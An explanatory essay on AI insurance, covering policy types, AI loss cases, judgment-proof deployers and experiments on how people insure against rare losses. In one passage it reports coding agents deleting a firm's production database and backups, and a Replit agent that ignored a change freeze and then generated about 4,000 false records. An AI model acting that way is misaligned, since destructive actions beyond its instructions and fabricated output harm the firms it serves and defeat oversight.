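# Why AI deployers may underinsure, and what uninsurable residual exposure means

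## How firms insure against losses caused by AI

A firm that uses artificial intelligence (AI) can lose money when the system fails, and people harmed by the system can sue the firm. An insurer takes on part of these losses by charging a fee in advance and agreeing to pay for certain kinds of loss. The cover is seldom complete, because some firms choose to buy little, others misjudge their risk, and insurers refuse to cover some losses. The firm or the people it has harmed bear whatever the insurer does not pay.

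### The parties and the two kinds of loss

The deployer is the firm that uses an AI system in its business or offers it to customers. It usually relies on a model it buys from another company, the model provider. Often a developer turns the provider's model into a product for the deployer, as Cursor does with its programming tool. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, names the bank JP Morgan Chase and the hospital group Kaiser Permanente as deployers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as providers.

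An AI deployer can harm its customers, who have a contract with it, and outsiders who don't, such as a pedestrian hit by its self-driving van. Insurers use the term "third party" for anyone, including a customer, who brings a claim against the insured firm.

A first-party loss is damage to the firm's own data, systems, operations or reputation. Legal liability is what the firm owes when its AI system harms someone else, who then sues. One failure can cause both. If an online shop's software wipes its order records, the shop loses sales, and customers who paid and received nothing may sue.

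One company's loss can also be another's liability. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, separates a deploying firm's operational losses, such as those from wrong or biased decisions, from the liability that a technology provider may face when its tools harm a business customer. In principle, a deployer can recover a loss from its provider, although the provider's contract usually caps what it will pay.

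### What AI losses have cost

Air Canada lost one of the best-known and smallest cases. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. Its answer was that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on another page of the website did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot provided.

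In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers. As the deployer, Air Canada was liable to the customer for CAD 812.02, of which CAD 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The sum is trivial for an airline, but the reasoning would apply to any other passenger who had relied on the same answer, and a chatbot can give the same answer thousands of times.

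PocketOS, a US startup that supplies software to rental businesses, was also a deployer, but the firm itself was harmed first. In April 2026 it was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent. (An AI agent is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, plans, and acts with little or no human oversight.) The agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its service ran on, along with the backups. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent did this with a single command to the firm's cloud host, Railway, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Some of PocketOS's clients could barely operate during that time.

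Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder blamed Railway, the host, as well as the agent, because Railway's system had wiped the backups along with the database. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, so PocketOS suffered a business interruption rather than a permanent loss of its records. Trout and colleagues describe an earlier incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then generated about 4,000 false records.

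The sums in the Wolf River case are far larger, but so far they are only claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, displayed a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. In March 2025 Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June its estimate was between $110 million and $210 million. The losses itemised in the complaint total much less, many hundreds of thousands of dollars, and include a $150,000 contract that one customer cancelled.

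In January 2026 a federal judge sent Wolf River's suit against Google back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The legal blog considers the suit stronger than earlier similar ones because Wolf River appears to have evidence of real economic loss. Google is an unusual deployer because it both runs the search feature and builds the model behind it, so there is no outside provider to share the cost.

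*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a range of AI losses from the Air Canada award to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Because the range spans six orders of magnitude, the paper concludes that a premium based on an "average" AI loss would be a guess. That conclusion is fair, but the range mixes different kinds of losses, since Anthropic paid as a model provider rather than as a deployer.

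The range also includes the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraud. According to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, fraudsters used deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices and video, to impersonate Arup's chief financial officer and authorise the transfers. None of Arup's own AI systems had failed, and any company could suffer the same kind of loss, whether or not it deploys AI.

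### The policies

No single standard policy covers all losses caused by AI. Most businesses hold separate policies, as the law firm Taft points out in *AI Risks*, and each covers certain types of claim. The table lists the main ones. Its examples draw partly on work by the law firms Jones Day (*Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions*, 2026) and Buchalter (2026), and on a guide by the broker WTW (*Insuring the AI Age*, 2025).

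| Policy | What it ordinarily covers | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Claims by others for bodily injury, property damage and personal injury | An autonomous vehicle hits a pedestrian |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Claims over mistakes or negligence in professional services | An accountant passes on a chatbot's wrong tax advice |
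| Technology E&O | Claims that a technology service or product did not perform as intended | A licensed AI tool gives a client inaccurate results |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of dealing with them | An attacker tricks an AI agent into disclosing customer records |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against a company's managers, and often the company, for mismanagement or misleading disclosures | Investors sue because the company overstated what its AI could do |
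| Employment practices liability | Claims by employees and job applicants, for instance over discrimination | A hiring tool screens out older applicants |
| Crime | The firm's own losses from theft and fraud | A deepfaked voice persuades an employee to wire money |

In practice, it is less clear which policy covers which loss. Buchalter notes that technology E&O policies typically exclude bodily injury and property damage, so a company whose AI product could hurt someone has to check whether its general liability policy covers these losses. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Thomas Bentz, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, says that if an AI program injures somebody, the claim might belong under general liability or cyber insurance, and that where such claims fit "is still kind of being figured out".

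The insurer Chubb expects that several policies may apply to many AI incidents, including cyber, crime, technology errors and omissions, media, directors and officers, and general liability. A deepfake fraud like the one against Arup may involve both crime and cyber cover. Crime policies often pay only a reduced amount for social engineering (tricking an employee into handing over money or access), and most enterprises have no crime policy, according to CSIS.

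A firm in PocketOS's position would naturally look first to a cyber policy. Whether a deletion by the firm's own coding agent counts as a "cyber event" depends on how the policy defines the term, and Trout and colleagues note that definitions still vary between insurers. The wording matters more because most existing policies do not mention AI, while a growing number of insurers are adding clauses that exclude it.

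### What a policy costs and what it pays

One hypothetical deployer is a lender that services thousands of loans with an AI agent built on an outside supplier's model. The agent answers borrowers' questions, records their payments and decides when to charge late fees. The lender has $20 million of free assets, which it could use to pay damages after meeting its other debts. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent mishandles accounts on such a scale that borrowers win $100 million in court, which becomes the lender's legal liability. The example assumes that nothing goes wrong in other years, although a real lender would face a range of losses, most of them small.

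The expected annual loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability in that year. The lender faces only one possible loss, a 1% chance of losing $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. A separate 10% chance of a $2 million loss would add $200,000 to that figure.

The premium, or price of the policy, has to exceed the expected loss the insurer takes on. The difference, called the loading, covers the cost of selling the policy, investigating claims and holding capital against bad years. If the loading came to half the expected loss, full cover would cost the lender $1.5 million a year. Firms that buy insurance therefore pay in more, on average, than they get back. They accept this small, known cost each year to avoid the risk of a loss they could not bear.

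Policies rarely cover an entire loss. The insured firm pays the first part, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Suppose the lender's policy has a $5 million retention and a $50 million limit above it. When the borrowers win their $100 million, the lender pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the lender still owes $45 million. The lender's total share is $50 million, two and a half times its free assets. An award as small as Moffatt's would normally fall within the retention, and the insurer might never hear of it.

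Limits usually apply to all claims in a policy year combined, so one large claim may use up the limit before a second is made. Many policies also contain sub-limits, which are lower ceilings for particular kinds of loss.

An insurer can make such promises because it pools many risks. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. Each firm will lose either nothing or the full million, but an insurer that covers them all expects 100 losses a year. If the losses are independent, the number will fall between about 80 and 120 in about 95% of years, so the insurer can usually predict its total payout to within 20%. But the losses may not be independent when thousands of deployers run the same few models.

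Insurers hold capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims, to cover years when losses are worse than expected. Regulators typically set the minimum based on a year so bad that it should occur once in 200 years, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors want a return on that capital, which is one reason insurers charge well above expected claims for cover against rare, enormous losses. Insurers also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to other companies and lets them write larger policies than they could bear alone.

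Insurance can also lead a firm to take more risk because the insurer will pay for losses, a tendency called moral hazard. For example, the lender might stop checking its agent's late fees after it buys a policy. A retention discourages this because the firm still pays at least part of every loss.

Adverse selection affects which firms buy insurance. Suppose one lender reviews its AI agent's decisions daily and has an expected loss of $500,000, while a careless competitor has an expected loss of $1.5 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might base both premiums on the average, $1 million. The careful lender finds this too expensive and declines, leaving the insurer with the careless lender at a premium that does not cover that lender's expected losses. Insurers have difficulty telling AI deployers apart because, as CSIS observes, they cannot independently verify which models a firm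 runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist.

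## When is a deployer underinsured?

A deployer is underinsured when it holds less cover than it should, and the right amount depends on whose interest counts. The firm's own benchmark is the amount of cover that leaves its owners best off after paying the premium. Society's benchmark is enough cover, together with the firm's own assets, to pay for all the harm it may do. The lender with $20 million of free assets and a 1% yearly chance of owing its borrowers $100 million would need slightly more than $80 million of cover to meet society's benchmark, but its owners may be better off buying none.

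### Why firms buy insurance at all

Homeowners insure because few of them could afford to rebuild after a fire. But an investor with shares in 200 companies barely notices when one of them loses a lawsuit, so protection against that loss is hardly worth the loading, the part of the premium above expected claims. According to Seigfreid's *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith argued in 1982 that a dislike of risk therefore cannot explain why large companies owned by such investors insure.

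Large companies nevertheless insure heavily. Main's *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations* reports a 1981 survey of the 500 largest US industrial companies. Of the 189 that responded, 55% said they insured more than three-quarters of what they saw as their insurable risk.

One explanation is that a large loss often leads to further costs. Cheyne and Nini (2010), in *Creditor Mandated Purchases of Corporate Insurance*, call these the costs of financial distress. They include bankruptcy expenses and the profitable investments a firm gives up when it runs short of money. A deployer that has paid a $15 million settlement may have to cancel a new product, or borrow at a high rate to finish it, so the settlement costs its owners more than $15 million. Employees, suppliers and customers may also demand better terms from a firm that could easily fail. Insurance benefits the owners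 if it saves them more in such costs than they pay in loading.

Taxes are another reason to insure. A company that loses a large sum in one year may be unable to deduct all of it, so steadier profits can lower its tax bill. They also let it borrow more, and it can usually deduct the interest.

Mayers and Smith also pointed out that insurers handle claims more cheaply than most firms because they do it routinely. An online retailer whose chatbot has misquoted prices to 500 customers may want the insurer's help handling the claims as much as its money.

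Often the law or a contract requires the firm to insure. Cheyne and Nini examined 3,106 credit agreements that listed US companies had signed between 1996 and 2005. Nearly all required the borrower to have insurance, and about 80% went beyond a standard clause. About a quarter of loans to companies with investment-grade credit ratings required particular types of cover, compared with more than three-quarters of loans to riskier companies. Cheyne and Nini suggest creditors want this protection because people who win a lawsuit against the borrower may compete with them for its assets. Creditors more often let large companies bear their own losses. Alcoa's April 2000 agreement, for example, allowed the aluminium producer to self-insure to the extent customary in its industry.

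### Sound reasons for buying little

The loading alone can justify not insuring losses that a firm can easily afford. If the lender also faced a 10% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, insuring it would cost $300,000 a year, of which $100,000 would be loading. The lender could pay $2 million from its free assets without much trouble, so it would be paying the loading for protection it hardly needs.

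Debt complicates the decision because creditors benefit from insurance that shareholders pay for. *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings* (2023) analyses a model in which a firm with a small amount of risky debt generally insures despite the loading. A heavily indebted firm's decision depends on the size of the loading.

In the early 1990s, the oil company BP insured mainly its smaller losses and bore very large ones itself, although companies are usually advised to do the opposite. According to *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 2020), BP insured smaller losses because insurers were good at assessing them and processing the claims. For very large losses, insurers had less money and less knowledge of the oil industry than BP. They would also have raised BP's premiums after a large claim to recover what they had paid, so BP would have ended up bearing the loss anyway.

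About ten years later, according to *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*, BP was buying only the insurance that laws or contracts required. Some of its potential losses exceeded $1 billion. Its insurance manager, Chris Perrott, saw no point in passing risk to a company smaller and financially weaker than BP. Coppack also quotes a broker who thought even very large energy companies benefit from the discipline insurers bring to managing risk.

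A firm may also grow careless because it expects the government to rescue it, which economists call "charity hazard". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and often charge nothing for this implicit protection. The firm's owners gain little by paying an insurer to cover losses that the state would absorb for free.

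The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) received such help after a cyberattack in 2025 halted production at its three UK factories. According to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*, JLR employed 34,000 people in the UK and its suppliers employed about 120,000. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, warned in its *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025) that other companies might now decide they did not need cyber insurance.

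JLR may not have been counting on a government rescue. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover facing costs of "millions per week" following cyberattack* (2025) reported that the company had no cyber insurance but was negotiating for some when the attack happened. The government's help was also worth less than an insurance payment, because JLR had to repay the loan over five years.

It is unclear whether governments would rescue AI companies. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive said he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort" for AI, but not to write insurance policies. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that US officials had no plans for a financial backstop. Both statements were about AI companies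 such as OpenAI. A mid-sized deployer has less reason to expect a rescue because its failure would threaten few other firms.

### The judgment-proof lender

Limited assets can make insurance a poor purchase even without a loading. At a fair premium, which equals the expected loss, $100 million of cover would cost the lender $1 million a year. Without insurance, the lender can lose only its $20 million, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $200,000 a year. The other $800,000 of the premium would protect the borrowers, who would otherwise bear the remaining $80 million if the event occurred.

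The lender is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court may order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000 in damages. That person treats the possible liability as if it were only $30,000. If they bought insurance for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go toward damages they would never have paid themselves.

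In Shavell's model, an injurer who cares only about average outcomes buys no insurance if the possible harm exceeds their assets. A risk-averse injurer buys full cover, but only if their assets are above a critical level. Let *y* be the injurer's assets, *h* the harm and *p* its probability, and let *U* measure how much the injurer values a given amount of wealth, with *U*(0) = 0. Going without insurance is better when

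(1 − *p*)*U*(*y*) > *U*(*y* − *ph*).

The left side is the value of keeping everything in the years when nothing goes wrong, and the right side is the value of paying a fair premium every year. Suppose the lender has a single cautious owner whose *U* is the square root of wealth. With wealth in millions of dollars, the left side is 0.99 × √20, or about 4.43, and the right side is √19, or about 4.36, so even this owner should decline the insurance. With the same attitude to risk, full cover would become worthwhile if the lender had about $50 million of assets.

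Buying less cover does not solve the problem, because roughly the first $80 million of cover benefits only the borrowers.

Being judgment-proof also weakens the lender's reason to prevent harm. Suppose it could pay staff $50,000 a year to review the agent's late fees, and this would cut the yearly chance of the $100 million loss from 1% to 0.9%. The review would reduce expected harm by $100,000 a year. But an uninsured lender would reduce its own expected loss by only $20,000, so it would save money by skipping the review. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

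Insurance can restore the lender's incentive to review its late fees if the insurer can see whether the review takes place. A fully insured lender that did the review would then pay $100,000 less in fair premiums, twice what the review costs. But if the insurer cannot tell, moral hazard remains, and a fully insured lender gains nothing by paying for the review.

This is one reason why the best legal requirement may be less than full cover, as Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The other is that some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. A deployer that falls short of society's benchmark leaves part of its costs to others, but that does not mean the law should make it insure in full.

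### When failure costs the owners more

So far we have assumed that the lender's owners have only $20 million to lose. Trout describes an objection by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that when a firm becomes insolvent, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets.

Suppose the lender's future profits are worth $150 million today. They depend on its licence and its customers' trust, so they would disappear if it failed. Going without insurance would then cost the owners an expected 1% of $170 million, or $1.7 million a year. Full cover costs $1.5 million, so it is now cheaper. The table compares four options, with the loading still at half the expected loss.

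| Cover | Yearly premium | Damages left unpaid after a $100 million award | Owners' expected yearly cost, counting present assets only | Owners' expected yearly cost, counting future profits too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 million | $0.20 million | $1.70 million |
| $50 million above a $5 million retention | $0.75 million | About $31 million | $0.94 million | $2.44 million |
| $85 million above a $15 million retention | $1.28 million | None | $1.43 million | $1.43 million |
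| $100 million with no retention | $1.50 million | None | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |

If the owners can lose only their present assets, their cheapest option is to buy no insurance. If they can also lose future profits, their cheapest option is the policy with the $15 million retention, which also meets society's benchmark. Full cover is better than none once future profits are worth more than $130 million.

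The $50 million limit is the worst option for owners with future profits to lose, because they pay a premium and the lender fails anyway. A real lender would benefit more from that policy, since it would also face smaller losses that the policy could help it survive. Shavell (1986) notes that partial cover can be the best choice when losses vary in size.

Future profits give a firm less reason to insure if it is likely to fail anyway. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, firms threatened mainly by poor profits take even less care than the judgment-proof argument predicts. The model is about care, but similar reasoning applies to insurance. A start-up with six months of cash left may fail before anyone sues it, so it has less reason to buy cover.

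### Chosen, mistaken and imposed underinsurance

A firm is underinsured by choice when it understands its risk and declines cover it could buy at a reasonable price. Such a firm has enough cover by its own benchmark, so it can be underinsured only by society's benchmark. A firm is underinsured by mistake when it misjudges its risk or its policies and buys less cover than would serve its own interest. A firm is underinsured because of the market when it would buy more cover, but insurers refuse or offer too little.

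A deployer that can't buy enough cover may buy none, which can look as if it didn't want insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists specialist AI liability policies, including one from Armilla with a limit of $25 million and one from AIUC, Trout's employer, with a limit of $50 million. If the lender could buy both, it would have $75 million of cover. Adding its $20 million of assets would still leave it at least $5 million short of the borrowers' $100 million award. Unless its older policies made up the difference, the lender would fail despite having paid both premiums. Owners with $150 million of future profits to protect might therefore buy neither policy, although they would gladly pay for $85 million of cover if they could get it.

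High prices also make it hard to tell whether a gap in coverage is chosen or imposed. Suppose an insurer cannot estimate the lender's risk and asks $5 million a year to cover an expected loss of $1 million. If the lender refuses but would have paid $1.5 million, the market has imposed the gap. If it would have refused at $1.5 million too, the lender has chosen the gap.

Consider a start-up that has $500,000 in the bank, runs an AI agent that schedules deliveries, and has no insurance. Its underinsurance is chosen if the founders worked out that they can lose at most $500,000 and decided that cover isn't worth the premium. Anyone the start-up owes more than $500,000 will then go partly unpaid. The underinsurance is mistaken if the founders wrongly believe that the model provider would pay for the agent's errors, and imposed if they asked several insurers for a quote and all of them refused.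 Such refusals may be less likely than they were, since *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists one AI policy for technology start-ups and another, launched in March 2026, for small businesses. To tell which kind of underinsurance this is, one has to know what the founders believed and what insurers offered them.

A large bank may also have no insurance for its AI systems. If it has $50 billion of capital and faces the same 1% chance of owing $100 million, it is not underinsured by either benchmark. It could pay its borrowers in full, and it saves $500,000 a year in loading by keeping the risk, much as BP did. But if its AI systems could cause $200 billion of harm, the bank could pay at most a quarter of the damages. If it has declined cover because it expects the government to pay the rest, it has chosen to be underinsured by society's benchmark.

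## Misplaced confidence as a reason for declining cover

A firm may decline insurance that would serve its owners because its managers underestimate the likelihood or size of a serious loss. They may also overrate their controls, the checks meant to catch an AI system's errors before those errors cause damage. Either mistake lowers the premium they are willing to pay. If that premium falls below the insurer's price, the firm goes without cover.

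Trout distinguishes two ways of underestimating a risk. Optimistic people know roughly how often a loss happens to others but think it is less likely to happen to them, like a manager who knows that coding agents sometimes delete databases but wrongly trusts the firm's own engineers to prevent it. Myopic people underestimate how often the loss happens to anyone, like a manager who thinks coding agents almost never delete databases.

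### How wrong do managers have to be?

For the lender with $150 million of future profits, going without insurance costs an average of $1.7 million a year. Buying $85 million of cover above a $15 million retention reduces that to $1.43 million, including about $1.28 million in premium. If its managers estimate the yearly chance of the $100 million award at 0.5% when it is actually 1%, going without seems to cost $850,000 a year and buying the policy $1.35 million, so they decline. Their mistake costs the owners an average of $275,000 a year.

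The managers would decline the policy if they put the chance below about 0.82%, an underestimate of only a fifth. If the lender's future profits were worth $1 billion, they would decline it only if they put the chance below about 0.13%, an eightfold underestimate. Modest overconfidence therefore changes the decision only when the case for insurance is fairly close.

Managers can also misjudge the size of a loss. If they believe that no court would award the borrowers more than $15 million, the policy looks worthless to them because they think it would never pay.

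Misplaced confidence does not always affect whether a firm insures. A loan agreement may require the firm to buy cover whatever its managers think, and a judgment-proof lender with no future profits to protect would decline cover even if it knew the true probability of a loss.

### Experiments on rare losses

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) is the best-known evidence that people neglect rare losses. Participants were asked to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. They would lose points if the ball was blue, unless they had bought insurance. One urn held a single blue ball among 1,000, with a loss of 1,000 points for drawing it. Another held 250 blue balls among 1,000, with a loss of 4 points for drawing one. The premium was always one point, equal to the expected loss.

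People bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones. Economists would expect risk-averse people to do the opposite, since insurance is most useful against losses too large to bear.

Kunreuther and Slovic, in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report the same pattern in a five-hour computer game. The players ran a farm, choosing each year what to plant, which fertilisers to use and which natural hazards to insure against. Their earnings in the game determined their pay.

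Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations for why people decline insurance. One is that people don't protect themselves against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold. Kunreuther and Slovic find this understandable, because anyone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done. The other is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. A person who feels this way would rather gamble than pay the premium.

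Overconfidence differs somewhat from both explanations. The players knew how many blue balls each urn held, so they could not have underestimated the odds. A deployer's managers have to estimate the odds themselves, so they could also underestimate them.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, describes a 1980 study by John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker that found the opposite preference when the losses were in money. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. The table shows the percentage who chose insurance when the premium equalled the expected loss.

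| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game of Slovic and colleagues (points) | Loss in the test by Theil (money) | Students in Vienna who chose insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

The Viennese students preferred to insure against the rare, large losses, and still did when Theil raised or lowered the premium. Theil concluded that the urns and points had produced the 1977 result. His comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the studies also differed in their instructions and probably in their language. But people have also bought more insurance against rarer losses when they stood to lose real money, so the 1977 experiments are weak evidence that people generally neglect rare losses.

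Even so, about 40% of Theil's students turned down insurance against the rarest loss at a fair price, which anyone who dislikes risk should accept. An average can also hide a split between two very different groups. In 1993, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey found that many participants bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, while others bid far more than the expected loss.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found much the same when large sums were at stake and the chance of loss was very small. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. If managers split the same way, some deployers would be underinsured by mistake and others would overpay.

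People may also change their minds after a loss. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, participants knew the chance of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and that neither would change between periods. Most (63%) made choices consistent with the standard economic theory of rational choice. But a sizeable number of uninsured participants bought insurance after they suffered a loss and were unhappy about having been uninsured, even though they had learned nothing new about the odds. A deployer that buys cover after a rival's AI system fails may have a better reason, because it learns something from the failure about how such systems behave.

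Coats and Bajtelsmit (2021), in *Optimism, overconfidence, and insurance decisions*, tested overconfidence directly. Sixty business students each earned $60 by answering questions from old driving tests, then decided whether to pay $14.50 for insurance against losing $45 of it. In one version, a student faced a 10% chance of losing the $45 at once. If that didn't happen, the computer picked one of the student's own quiz answers at random and took the $45 if the answer was wrong. In another version, the computer picked an answer from someone else's quiz.

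In the first of these versions, a student who got 30% of the questions wrong faced a 37% chance of loss, or an expected loss of $16.65, so insurance was a bargain. But a student who thought only 10% were wrong would have put the expected loss at $8.55 and might well have declined the insurance.

Surprisingly, students who overrated their own scores were not significantly less likely to insure. Those who were highly optimistic about other people's scores were less likely to insure, and tended to buy too little. If deployers behave similarly, misplaced trust in the provider's model may reduce their demand for insurance more than misplaced trust in their own checks does. A study of sixty students is weak evidence for this, but the two kinds of trust are worth measuring separately.

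### Do managers make the same mistakes?

Students and homeowners usually decide alone, whereas a large company has risk managers and brokers to advise it and may have insured against rare losses for decades. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a survey of 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many knew nothing about the insurance on offer or had the facts wrong, and many had little idea how likely or costly a disaster was. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid, so hopes of a government rescue can't explain why they had no cover.

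The best evidence that companies behave differently comes from terrorism insurance. In *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2011) studied 1,808 US clients of the broker Marsh in 2007, 59% of which had bought terrorism cover. Those with full data had limits averaging 48% of the value of their insured property, not much below the 55% for their ordinary property insurance.

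The economists reasoned that managers who underestimated the risk of an attack would readily cut their cover when its price rose, as homeowners do with hurricane insurance. But they estimated that a 10% price rise reduced the amount of terrorism cover bought by only 2.4%, compared with 2.9% for ordinary property cover.

These estimates come only from companies that had bought terrorism insurance. Any managers who dismissed the risk altogether would be among the 41% without it, along with managers who had good reasons to decline. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also found that companies better able to bear their own losses bought less terrorism cover, which suggests that some of the low demand was reasonable.

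Terrorism insurance was also unusually easy to buy. US law required insurers to offer it, and the federal government gave them free reinsurance that paid 85% of their losses above a deductible. The attacks of September 2001 were recent and vivid. Before then, insurers had thought terrorism so improbable that standard policies did not mention it and nobody calculated a price for it, so evidently professionals can also neglect a rare loss if they have not yet seen one.

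Trout argues that research confirms managers have the same biases as consumers, although older firms in industries that have already suffered disasters tend to manage rare risks better. But even these firms, such as old banks, have little experience with AI agents.

De Smidt and Botzen, in *Perceptions of corporate cyber risks and insurance decision-making*, surveyed professionals who handle risk and insurance, mainly at large companies. Trust in their own organisation's capabilities significantly affected how likely and how costly they thought a cyberattack would be. According to *Cyber Risk Awareness of German SMEs* (2024), de Smidt and Botzen observed a "not in my organization effect", a tendency to be optimistic about one's own employer. A deployer's managers might make a similar mistake about their controls. But some organisations do have better defences than others, so some of this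 trust is deserved.

Confidence can also come from knowing more than outsiders do. *CEO Overconfidence or Private Information?* studies US property and liability insurers, using two common measures of chief executives' overconfidence: the stock options they hold and the company shares they buy. Insurers whose chief executives scored higher took less risk, as measured by their demand for reinsurance, and performed better. The paper suggests these executives may have had good private information about their companies. A deployer's managers may likewise know that their AI agent is safer than an insurer assumes.

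Low demand for insurance among business owners need not come from overconfidence either. Feng, Du and Hennessy (2019), in *Depressed Demand for Higher Coverage Crop Insurance Contracts*, asked US corn and soybean farmers what they would pay for crop insurance. The median farmer would pay no more than the subsidised price, which is around half of the fair premium (the expected payout). Farmers know their trade well, and Feng and colleagues attribute the result to how people weigh gains and losses rather than to ignorance of the odds.

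Kunreuther and Slovic reject the argument, often assumed by economists, that competition will eventually eliminate firms that make such mistakes. When losses are rare, competition eliminates these firms slowly. If many identical lenders each face a 1% yearly chance of ruin, about 90% of those without insurance will survive ten years. Each survivor will have saved nearly $1.3 million a year in premiums, and its managers may look shrewder than those of insured rivals.

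Managers may also neglect rare losses because, as Trout points out, they often hold a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. If the lender's head of operations expects to leave in four years, the chance that the $100 million award comes before then is about 4%. Declining the insurance may suit this manager, even without overconfidence, although the owners would want it. Over 25 years, the same 1% yearly chance becomes about 22%, and Kunreuther and Slovic report that people took more interest in insurance when an experimenter lengthened the period in this way.

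### Surveys about AI

Trout and colleagues compare two surveys to argue that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, underestimate AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

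One survey asked underwriters to judge their customers, while the other asked businesses to describe themselves. "Adequate" is also a lower standard than "mature". A law firm that uses AI only to summarise documents might manage its AI risk adequately without having any rules for autonomous agents.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether deployers are overconfident. If four in five businesses do not call their governance of agents mature, most of them apparently know that their controls are incomplete. They may still underestimate the losses that could follow, but neither survey measured that. If the comparison shows any overconfidence, it is the underwriters'. An underwriter who overrates a deployer's governance will charge it too little, which makes the deployer more likely to buy cover.

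Other surveys suggest that many firms are worried. According to Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses and found that over 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that most managers ignore the risk.

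They are much weaker evidence that firms will buy enough cover. Suppose the lender pays $400,000 a year for its existing liability policies. An extra 10% would be $40,000, but the policy it needs costs about $1.28 million. Managers who thought the $100 million award was ten times less likely than it is would still value that policy at about $155,000 a year. They could honestly say they would pay 10% more, then decline the policy when they saw the price. Some respondents might pay far more than 10%, but the answer doesn't show how many.

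People can also tell an interviewer they want insurance without having to pay for it or accept a particular limit, retention and set of exclusions. Respondents to the Geneva Association's survey already made insurance decisions for their firms, so they may have been more interested in cover than a start-up founder who has never spoken to a broker.

Firms' statements about slowing down are equally hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Firms may still have delayed their riskiest projects while expanding others, or spending might have grown even faster without their fears. A firm that has slowed down may also need less insurance, or may feel safe enough to decline it.

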